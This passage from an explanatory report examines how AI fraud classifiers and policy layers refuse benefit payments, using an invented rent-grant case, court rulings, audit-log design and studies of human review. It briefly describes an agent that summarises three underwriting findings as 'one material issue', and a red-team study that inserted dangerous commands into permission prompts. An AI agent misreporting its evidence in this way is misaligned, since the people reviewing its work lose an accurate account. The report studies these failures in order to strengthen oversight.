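To find out whether it did, the office has to rerun the same version of the model with the fact changed. But if either fact alone would put the score above 0.80, changing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. The office also has to choose what to replace a fact with. An account that nobody else uses is an obvious replacement for a shared one, but there is no obvious replacement for a tenant's age.

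Lawyers may still reject what these methods find. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that legal experts disagreed with techniques that select the passages behind a classifier's predictions of European Court of Human Rights outcomes. The techniques may misreport what the classifier relies on, or the classifier may rely on passages that lawyers consider irrelevant. Language models were not a reliable substitute for the expert. On 30 documents, their agreement with one expert was mostly no better than fair, and the measurements were too uncertain to rely on.

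If the classifier relies on irrelevant material, a better explanation makes the refusal harder to defend. Suppose a rerun shows that the tenant's postcode caused the refusal. That explanation is faithful, but the scheme doesn't exclude anyone for living in a particular street. The office then knows it has no lawful reason to refuse, and should pay the grant if the tenant otherwise qualifies.

### Rulings on systems that learn

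Courts have been most wary of systems that change their own criteria. In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities make more administrative decisions solely by algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). It upheld the law but required authorities to understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

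Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reviewed the use of software that had assigned teachers to schools, in some cases far from home. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it accepted that authorities could automate such decisions but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which people and courts must be able to understand. This includes knowing who created it, how it produces decisions, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court added that a person must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate.

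The software in the Italian cases matched teachers to posts and did not learn from data, but the court also addressed learning systems in its April judgment. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the court recommended frequent testing, updating and correction in its early rulings. Such checks can reveal that a model treats a group badly, but they don't explain why the software sent an individual teacher to a distant province.

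In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered software that screens air passengers' booking data for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. EU law requires authorities to set the screening criteria in advance. The Court held that this rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

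The Court also noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the software's match for at least five out of six people it had identified. The law already required a person to check each match individually, and the Court insisted on that check.

None of these rulings prohibits every classifier. The housing office's fraud model doesn't change between applications, and staff decide when to retrain it. An office that tests and approves each version could argue that it has kept control. But a fixed model can still be opaque. Under French law, a comparable authority would still have to explain the result in detail, and the Court of Justice's concern about effective remedies also applies to fixed models.

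### Three positions on classifier reasons

The strictest view is that a classifier cannot give legally adequate reasons. Pasquale comes close to this view for most contested decisions, arguing that a legal opinion should reflect real engagement with a person's case, whereas generative AI only predicts the next token. The experiments support part of his concern, since a model can name the correct rule without applying it.

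However, this view goes too far if it rules out every refusal that involved a classifier. Pasquale himself accepts that a simple description is enough when a computer identifies a car passing a red light on video. The software finds a fact, the traffic code makes that fact an offence, and the driver can check the video. Software can play the same role in a grant decision if it finds a matching bank account and the scheme's rules make the match relevant.

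On a more permissive view, a classifier's reasons are acceptable if it fixes the rationale before the verdict and cites a written rule and checkable facts. The operator then can't substitute a different reason after a complaint, which *Chenery* forbids American agencies to do, and the tenant has something specific to dispute. *AdaGuard* (2026) builds part of this into a classifier's training. The model must write separate reasoning for each rule, and a second model checks that the final decision follows from it.

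*JPO* (2026) offers evidence that the order also matters when developers train a model. To train a system that predicts criminal judgments, a teacher model was given the outcome of each case and wrote an example rationale. Without further instructions, it argued backwards from the outcome. When it was prompted to reason forwards from the facts, the trained model responded markedly better to 500 test cases in which legal experts had changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs.

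A classifier can write its rationale before its verdict without basing the verdict on it. Na's classifier wrote its reasoning first, but its verdict was apparently already settled. The office can make the verdict depend on the stated findings by using the separation that Bhadane and colleagues favour. The model would report only findings, such as "same account as two other applications", and a rule engine would apply the scheme to those findings alone. The verdict would then necessarily rest partly on the reported finding.

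This works only if the office can check the finding independently. It can confirm a matching account in its own database. But if the model's output is that the three applicants form one household, that may be only its fraud classification restated in the rule's terms. The office could then cite a clear rule correctly, but it would have no better evidence than before.

A third position is that classifiers may screen cases, but a rule or a person must supply the ground for refusal. Ferrari Zumbini describes a related limit in German law, which allows fully automated administrative decisions only where the authority has no discretion. Nearly all the legal systems she studied would reject a refusal that cites only an AI program's "negative opinion".

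Screening can still decide the outcome if flagged claims wait too long, or if officers accept the classifier's flag without finding their own grounds.

An office can check for an independent ground by removing the score, the flag and any generated rationale from the file and asking whether the remaining material justifies a refusal. For the $900 grant, that leaves a bank account that appears in two other applications and a rule of one grant per household. These justify asking the tenant who uses the account, but not refusing the grant. If the tenant's own form listed the two other applicants as members of the household, the office could refuse under section 4 without citing the score as a ground.

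The third position is the safest for decisions about someone's money, home or legal status. The second can be enough when a denial is easy to reverse and the person affected can override it. For example, when auto mode blocks a developer's command, the developer can read the named rule and then approve the action or run the command personally, but a tenant who is refused a grant can't approve it themselves.

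### The reply that people rationalise too

Defenders of classifiers can fairly reply that people also partly construct their reasons after the fact. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and when they missed one, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. An official who refuses a grant on instinct could likewise write a letter that sincerely gives the wrong reasons.

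The reasons people give for their decisions are a poor standard for accuracy, so courts check them against the file, as in the census case. A classifier should not fail merely because its rationale might be incomplete.

The comparison does not make a classifier's rationale adequate, however. An official can answer for a reason and is presumptively committed to it in later cases, but nobody is committed to a generated rationale unless the office adopts it. Officials also tend to make different mistakes, while a single model can repeat the same mistake in every file.

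Software is easier to test than a person. An official can't decide the same claim twice without remembering the first decision, but the office can run its fraud model on the tenant's file a thousand times, changing one fact each time. The office can't excuse an untested explanation by pointing out that people rationalise too if it could have checked in seconds whether the bank account changed the result.

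## Keeping a record that supports the reasons

The housing office can rerun its fraud model on a tenant's file only if it still has the version it used and the facts that went into it. By the time the tenant appeals, staff may have retrained the model, rewritten the rule and updated the file. Anyone checking the refusal letter must then rely on what the office stored when the policy layer blocked the payment.

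### One log entry

To reconstruct a verdict, a reviewer needs eight things. The table gives them for the $900 rent grant, with invented details.

| Part of the entry | What the housing office stores |
|---|---|
| Request | Housing agent proposed to pay $900 on application RG-2041 at 09:14:02 on 4 May 2026 |
| Facts and their sources | Bank account also appears on RG-1987 and RG-2003 (grants database); address changed in March (tenancy register); assets of $3,150 (applicant's bank statement) |
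| Policy | Rule FRAUD-01, version 12: "Deny payment if the fraud score exceeds 0.80. Ground: suspected repeat claim by one household (scheme, section 4)." |
| Model and threshold | Fraud model 3.2; threshold 0.80 |
| Output | Score 0.83; deny; payment not sent |
| Rationale and time of creation | Score would be 0.30 without the account match. Calculated with model 3.2 at 09:14:05 |
| Human action | None before the denial. Officer 27 confirmed the arrears and the hearing date at 11:05 but did not review the denial |
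| Notice | Copy of the refusal letter, sent at 14:30 |

The office stores the rule's wording because "FRAUD-01" may refer to something different next year. It stores the source of each fact so that a reviewer knows where to look for a mistake. The rationale's timestamp shows whether the office wrote it before or after a complaint. This rationale came three seconds after the verdict so, strictly speaking, it was calculated after the fact. But it used the same model and inputs, and the tenant had not yet heard about the refusal.

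Without the detail about the officer, the entry would show only "officer 27, 11:05", and the office could later argue that a person had reviewed the refusal and that the rules on solely automated decisions therefore did not apply.

The office also needs to keep the original evidence, not just the agent's account of it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance application in which a parser finds three departures from the underwriting guidelines. The agent sums these up as "one material issue" and recommends insuring the property. Their control layer keeps the three findings and stores the summary separately, as an assertion. If it kept only the summary, nobody could later see that the summary disagrees with the findings. A housing office would have to store the tenant's note about the housemates alongside whatever the agent wrote about it.

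### What the entry can prove

The sample entry shows that rule FRAUD-01 required a denial. It doesn't show that the rule is a sound way to apply section 4, which limits grants per household rather than per bank account, or that the facts are right. If the tenant mistyped one digit of the account number, the log would contain the wrong number and a correct calculation based on it.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express a similar limit as a formula. Their policy algebra is a method for combining restrictions from several sources so that the result is never looser than any one of them. They split the risk that a policy layer lets through an unsafe action into two parts:

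Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong facts) + Pr(unsafe action allowed, given the right facts)

The algebra reduces only the last term. In their tests, 44 of 842 unsafe events still got through, which they attribute to wrong or missing context, such as mislabelled documents and outdated information about services. The same split applies to wrongful refusals. A complete log doesn't reduce either term and only helps someone find out afterwards which one caused the error.

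The log entry can't replace the refusal letter, because a tenant would struggle to read it, but it makes the letter possible to check. The adequate refusal notice for the $900 grant made three claims about the decision: the account matched two others, no staff member reviewed the denial first, and the software would have allowed the payment without the match. Each claim corresponds to something in the entry. If the office had kept no log, the tenant's adviser could not tell this letter from one a language model had made up.

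### Measuring the quality of a record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless its records let an auditor reconstruct what it did, and sets out five conditions for this. The table shows how a housing office could fail each one.

| Condition | The auditor's question | A failure at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a call to the payment tool but not the amount |
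| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits the blocked tenancy lookup that led the agent to reject a claim |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log omits the threshold |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log identifies the agent that requested the payment but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

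A large log can still fail these tests. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log has no field for something a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed that rule, however many events it contains. For example, an office whose log has a million entries but doesn't record its threshold couldn't use the log to show that any fraud denial followed the policy.

Before deployment, developers can scan the code for tools that leave no usable log. While the agent runs, a policy layer can intercept each action and write the record as it decides. Afterwards, an auditor can try to reconstruct events from whatever records survive. Of these three ways to obtain evidence, only interception can both observe an action live and create protected evidence of it.

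Interception also seems fast enough for a housing office. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a policy layer that writes a signed record of each tool call. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, checking one payment for each of 10,000 applications would add 83 seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The tests were small and members of the team had built Aegis, but even a much slower system would still suit this use.

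Reconstructing the reasons for a refusal afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them at the time. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. It correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens in the main tests. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method may help to identify the agent that wrote a false summary of a tenant's file, but it can't recover a threshold that nobody recorded.

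Tripathi and colleagues propose a simple measure of the record itself, which they call audit completeness. It is the share of events for which the log contains every required field:

audit completeness = events with every required field ÷ all events

If the required fields are the eight parts of the sample entry, that entry scores 1. It would score 0 without the time of the rationale, because the ratio counts only complete entries. Nian and colleagues' measure of record fidelity would give the incomplete entry 7/8, or 0.875. The stricter ratio is the better warning, since the missing part could be the threshold. If 440 of the office's 454 fraud refusals had complete entries, the ratio would be 97%, and nobody could fully reconstruct the refusals given to 14 tenants.

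In tests on 1,936 events, Tripathi and colleagues' system achieved 98.6% audit completeness, compared with 71.9% for a system that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools.

However, the result depends on which fields count as required. The paper's sample record includes the actor, the action, the decision and the budget before and after. It has no field for the wording of the rule or the notice to the person, and it stores a hash of the result instead of the result itself. This record could be complete by the paper's standard and still score 0 against the housing office's list.

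### Hash chains and signatures

Suppose an official facing an appeal changes "None before the denial" to "Reviewed by officer 27" in the log entry for the $900 grant. In an ordinary database, the change might go unnoticed. A hash chain makes it detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each log entry includes the code of the entry before it, so the altered entry's code will no longer match the one in the next entry.

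The official could hide the change by recalculating every later code. A digital signature makes this harder. The policy layer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the entry has not changed since. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of four levels of protection, followed by hash chains, logs that allow additions but no deletions, and logs with no protection.

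None of this shows that an entry was true when the layer wrote it, since a signed entry can still contain a mistyped account number. A signature also doesn't rule out earlier changes. If the office first signs its log in June, staff could already have altered the entries from May. And an action that the layer never recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

An office that controls both the log and the key could still rewrite the log from May onwards and sign it again. It can rule this out by sending the latest code every evening to an outsider, such as the city auditor, whose copies would not match a rewritten log. The auditor receives only codes, which reveal nothing about the tenants.

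### Legal duties to keep records

American courts normally review a federal agency's decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the transportation secretary had approved a highway through a Memphis park without formal findings, and the government defended the approval with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as post hoc rationalisations and required a review of the full record. Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts*, a case about a refused bank charter, the Court held that judges should look to the existing record, "not some new record made initially in the reviewing court".

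Under *Overton Park*, the one remedy left for an inadequate record was to question the officials who took part in the decision. When a policy layer blocks a payment, there may be no such official. The log may then be the only evidence of what the decision was based on, and if it is inadequate, a court would probably have to send the case back. The federal rule doesn't bind a city housing office, but many states review their agencies' decisions in a similar way.

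In the Federal Court of Canada case *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the applicants did not file a motion for the material that the Chinook software had produced. They thought a motion would be pointless because the immigration department deleted all of that material every day. Justice Battista set the refusal aside without needing the material, but he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly for files with risk indicators. He also quoted an appeal judge's concern that withholding the documents behind a decision could make the decision immune from review.

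A policy layer that deleted its records would be harder to defend. Most of what Chinook displayed also existed in the main case system, but a fraud score that a layer calculates, uses and discards may exist nowhere else. Justice Battista also distinguished earlier cases in which courts set decisions aside because a gap in the record left it unclear whether the decision maker had received an applicant's evidence. The tenant could make that argument about the note on the housemates if the log doesn't show whether any person or software received it.

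The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires federal departments to document automated decisions, in line with the government's general directive on services and digital systems and in support of monitoring, data governance and reporting. The clause doesn't list what a record must contain. Departments have some record duties even for software outside the automated-decision directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* notes that information-management rules still apply to AI that takes no part in administrative decisions.

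The EU's AI Act has more specific rules for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider that develops the system to keep the logs that are under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer that uses it. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

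These duties do not apply yet. The Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing eligibility for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. This strengthens the argument that the right to an explanation in Article 86 has no systems to apply to until those rules take effect.

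The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how operators can comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

An operator could meet these duties and still keep a poor record. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and, like Article 86, it probably doesn't cover a rule engine. Six months may also be too short to keep entries, since the ordinary time limit for a damages claim in Germany, for example, is three years. A housing office would do better to keep each entry until the tenant can no longer challenge the refusal.

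### The costs of keeping records

A complete log duplicates private information about people. The sample entry contains a tenant's assets and bank account and links them to two strangers' applications. The GDPR requires operators to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with this. They suggest redaction, restricted access and selective recording, but do not establish how much an operator can remove before the record stops being useful.

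The office can start by recording only the facts that a rule or model used, and by identifying other applications by number. After a few weeks, it can delete records of blocked calls that affected no one, provided it first checks that none of those calls led the agent to reject a claim.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the office needs to plan how it will delete personal data. It can keep the data in a separate store and put only a hash of it in the chain, which then stays intact when the data is deleted at the end of the retention period. A plain hash of a bank account number offers little protection, since anyone could hash every possible number until one matched. To prevent this, the office can add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the data. The office must keep the data itself until the retention period ends, because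 nobody can work back from a hash to the reason for a refusal.

Logs can also become evidence in unrelated lawsuits. In 2025, a federal court in New York hearing news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A tenant's lawyer could similarly request the log entries for everyone the fraud model blocked, and might find that nearly two-thirds of those people were honest.

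This gives an office a motive to keep fewer records, but deleting them is also risky. American courts can penalise a party for losing electronic records it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit. An office without records would also struggle to defend a correct refusal.

### Replaying a verdict after a model update

The logged score and threshold are enough to replay the rule. To check the score of 0.83, the housing office would also need model 3.2, the original inputs and the code that prepared them. A conventional fraud model takes up little space, so the office can keep every version for as long as it keeps the refusals. A score from a classifier built on a vendor's language model is harder to reproduce, because the vendor may withdraw the old version. Even an unchanged language model can give slightly different outputs for the same input, which could matter for a score as close to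 the threshold as the tenant's.

Running the old file through a new model doesn't solve this. Suppose version 4.0 gives the tenant a score of 0.76. That score is a good reason to reconsider the claim, because the office would now pay it, but it doesn't show why version 3.2 blocked the payment. A score of 0.86 wouldn't justify the old refusal either, since version 4.0 may rely on different facts.

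If the office can't keep the old version, it has to test the decisive facts on the day of the refusal and store the results, as in the sample entry. It can also require the vendor by contract to keep each version available until the appeal period ends. A classifier that allows neither should not be allowed to refuse anyone unless a person makes the decision, because a later reviewer would have only a number and no way to tell what produced it.

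## Escalating to a person who can decide

Passing a claim to an officer helps only if the officer can get information the policy layer lacked and has the power to act on it. An officer who sees only a score of 0.83 and two buttons, "confirm" and "override", has no better basis for a decision than the software had, so the tenant gains nothing from the wait.

### What the officer needs to receive

For the $900 rent grant, the policy layer could send an officer this note:

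> Application RG-2041 is for a $900 grant for overdue rent. The payment is on hold because the applicant's bank account also appears on RG-1987 and RG-2003, and the scheme allows one grant per household (section 4). We do not know whether the three applicants form one household. The applicant's note describes the other two as housemates. You can pay the grant, ask the applicant for more information, or refuse the application. Please decide by 11 May. After that the case goes to the duty manager, who can also approve it and must decide by 12 May. The eviction hearing is on 14 May.

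The officer learns from the note why the payment is on hold, which fact is in dispute, what the options are, by when to decide, and who takes over if they don't. The note's question is about the household because an officer can settle that with a phone call, whereas no officer could recalculate the score.

The note also has to reach someone with enough authority. In the insurance application that Bhadane and colleagues describe, a junior underwriter approves cover after reading only the agent's summary of the problems. The software would let the junior underwriter issue the policy, but company rules require a senior underwriter for a property worth $8.2 million. The control layer therefore sends the case to a senior underwriter, with the recorded facts and any statements that contradict them. A housing office would have a similar problem if it sent holds to a clerk who could refuse a claim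 alone but needed a manager's permission to pay one.

The layer also has to recheck the officer's approval just before the payment goes out. Bhadane and colleagues tested this kind of check on 42 cases they scripted themselves. Rechecking approvals after the facts changed reduced actions with adverse effects from 15 to one, but raised the share of actions sent to a person from 11.6% to 32.6%. Real workloads may differ from the scripted cases. At the housing office, spending 20 minutes on each of the 454 claims above the fraud threshold would take about 150 hours of staff time.

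The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, recommends limiting how many cases a reviewer handles per shift. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also warns that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The office's fraud check stops nearly two honest tenants for every fraudster, so it arguably fails that standard. Improving the model might help tenants more than hiring officers to correct it.

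### Holding, denying or ending the task

A hold is only one of the ways a policy layer can respond when it can't allow a payment.

| Response | What happens to the claim | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for an officer | It stays open until the officer decides | The facts are in doubt or the scheme leaves room for judgment |
| Hold for evidence | It stays open until the tenant replies | Only the tenant can supply the missing fact |
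| Deny | It closes, and the tenant can appeal | A rule bars payment and nobody can waive it |
| End the agent's task | It stays open, but nobody is working on it | The agent is malfunctioning |

Escalation is pointless if nobody has the power to approve the action. Bhadane and colleagues' layer denies an action, rather than escalating it, when no one may authorise it. If the tenant's undisputed assets exceed the housing scheme's fixed limit, an immediate denial with full reasons lets the tenant look for help elsewhere instead of losing a week before the hearing while the case sits in an officer's queue.

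Ending the task is the easiest response to overlook because it produces neither a refusal nor a case for an officer. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks, which works because a developer is normally there to answer, but a tenant isn't watching the housing agent. If the agent stops at 2 a.m., the software needs to open an escalation automatically, or the claim may sit untouched until the tenant calls.

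An unanswered hold becomes a refusal in practice once the tenant suffers the loss, so the office also has to choose what happens if the duty manager misses the date. On the earlier figures, 35% of claims above the threshold are fraudulent, so paying an unchecked $900 claim would lose about $317 on average, even if the office recovered none of the money. Refusing it would wrong an honest tenant nearly two-thirds of the time.

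On those numbers, paying is the better choice, provided the scheme lets the office pay before it has finished checking. But fraudsters might exploit a known rule that late claims get paid, so payment should be the last resort, after a second person has had a chance to decide.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

An officer's role can also change which law applies. In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so an operator has a motive to describe a cursory human check as meaningful involvement.

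European and UK regulators have used much the same test for years. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised it by saying that reviewers must weigh up a recommendation, not apply it routinely, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

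The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, sets five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

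The ICO applies these criteria to every decision. If officers check one refusal in ten, the other nine are still automated. A person must also review the decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what that person did. The Dutch regulator took a similar view of timing in the Uber case. Its deputy chair said the decisions to deactivate drivers "should first have been reviewed by a human" (quoted in Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

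A review that the tenant requests after the refusal is a separate safeguard, which UK law calls human intervention. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation has up to a month to respond to such a request, and two more months if the request is complex. That response could come too late for a tenant with a hearing in ten days, who needs the officer to look at the case before the refusal.

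A recruitment process can pass the test for some candidates and fail it for others. Most employers told the regulator that their hiring managers made the decisions and that software only supported them. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. A housing office should therefore examine how officers handle the claims they refuse, because careful work on approved claims doesn't help the people who were refused.

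The ICO's draft may also exclude some refusals under written rules. Under the draft, software does not make a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The housing office could argue that its asset limit is the same kind of rule. That reading of "decision" is narrower than the Dutch regulator's, and if it were accepted, the tenant would not have the automated-decision safeguards because the rule was simple. The office would still have a duty to give reasons under housing or public law.

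According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers in the EU to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The tenant's note about the housemates is one such factor. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that if a person accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS says operators should presume this is happening where staff rely heavily on recommendations.

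Reviewers with formal authority to override a system may still hesitate to use it, for fear of being blamed if the system turns out to be right. The EDPS checklist recommends that reviewers be able to halt a system without reprisal, and that two people independently check decisions with serious effects. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the UK Parliament's human rights committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need practical power to act in the time they have.

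The UK guidance could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO also asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November, including on logging and on who is legally responsible for the data.

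### What people catch when they review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people review an AI agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

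The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

People also added little to the classifier. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

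Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most prompts concern safe commands, and users may reject plans because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more when they have a real choice. That is a reason to ask a housing officer to say who lives in the household rather than to confirm a score.

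The study has clear limits as evidence about refusals. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Every inserted command was dangerous by design, so the study measured how often people stop a harmful action they could allow. A housing officer instead has to find the honest claims among those the software has already stopped. The study does not show how often people correct a wrongful denial.

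Officers could still deny many honest tenants a grant there by confirming holds out of habit. If they confirmed 97% of the 454 holds, they would release only 14. Even if all 14 of those tenants were honest, another 280 honest tenants would go without a grant.

Independent studies of officials have had more mixed results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with child protection workers who decide which reports to investigate. Giving the workers access to an algorithm's predictions reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not mechanically follow the predictions, and notes of their discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to other information. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

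*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Other research it covers found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. But overriding the algorithm can also introduce bias, and one study linked overrides to longer sentences for Black people.

Experts can also follow bad advice. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

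None of these studies concerns refused benefits. The closest evidence comes from Michigan, where 44% of the fraud findings made with human involvement were wrong. The child protection trial is more encouraging, perhaps because the workers discussed each case and could use information beyond the prediction. The housing office can at least check how well its own officers review claims. The EDPS checklist recommends inserting simulated errors into reviewers' work and recording how they respond. Each month the office could add a few made-up claims from honest applicants to the queue of holds, since an officer who refuses them all is probably not reviewing the real claims either.

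### Whether the officer must question the tool

If an officer did make the decision, a refused tenant in England could argue that the officer knew too little about the software. The argument starts from *Tameside* (1976), in which Lord Diplock held that a decision maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary in that case had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them.

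Huq argues that this duty should extend to AI tools. When a recommendation materially influences a decision, the official would have to make reasonable inquiries into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far those inquiries go would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

The existing duty leaves officials a lot of freedom. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A further inquiry can be sensible without being legally necessary. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

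According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and argues in his textbook *Administrative Law* that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig also suggests that courts review decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can address these concerns, because what an official needs to know to decide rationally depends on how they make the decision. If an official relies substantially on a score, the score's reliability may matter so much that refusing without checking it would be irrational.

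For the rent grant, Huq's approach would probably be enough. An office could hardly refuse a claim for scoring 0.83 without finding out how many claims above 0.80 are honest. Craig's concern matters more in closer cases. Suppose the office tested the model two years ago and has since changed its application form. Retesting would have been sensible, but under *Plantagenet Alliance* the failure to retest would not by itself make the refusal unlawful, even if the tenant lost their home.

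The office can test each version of the model once and add the result to every escalation, so individual officers don't need to audit it. The result might read, "About 65 of every 100 claims above this threshold are honest." The EDPS checklist recommends showing reviewers a confidence score, but an uncalibrated score such as 0.83 would mislead them.

### Whose reasons the notice gives

After a real review, the refusal notice should give the officer's reasons, because those are now the grounds for the decision. They may have little to do with the score. Suppose the officer phones the tenant and learns that the other two applicants are the tenant's partner and adult son. The central part of the notice might read:

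> Our software paused your claim because two other applications gave the same bank account. I then reviewed it. Your note describes the other applicants as housemates, but when we spoke on 8 May you told me that they are your partner and your son and that you live as one household. The scheme allows one grant per household (section 4), and your partner received one on 21 April. I have therefore refused your claim.

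The officer is free to agree with the software and cite the same facts, after considering whether they justify a refusal without the score.

Copying the machine's rationale under an officer's name is inadequate, however well it is written. It implies that a person weighed the case when nobody did, and it may lead the tenant to believe that the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. The stated reasons may not be what produced the model's verdict, and they aren't the officer's own, so the officer can't answer questions about them. Canadian judges have set aside visa refusals whose stock phrases did not address the applicant's evidence, and a fluent generated paragraph can also fail to address the evidence.

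The office can make copying less likely by asking officers to write down their ground before they see any generated draft. It should require this whether or not they agree with the software, whereas the Home Office tool required an explanation only when officials rejected its recommendation. If an officer can't state a ground, the office should either pay the claim or send it to someone who can investigate further. If the office refuses anyway, it has to say in the notice that software made the decision.

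## Giving the person a way to contest the refusal

A good refusal notice tells the tenant why the housing office blocked the $900 grant. To get the money, the tenant also has to see the evidence, respond to it, and reach someone who can reverse the decision before the eviction hearing on 14 May. EU and UK data protection law both let people contest some automated decisions, but neither sets out these steps in much detail.

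### From the refusal to the payment

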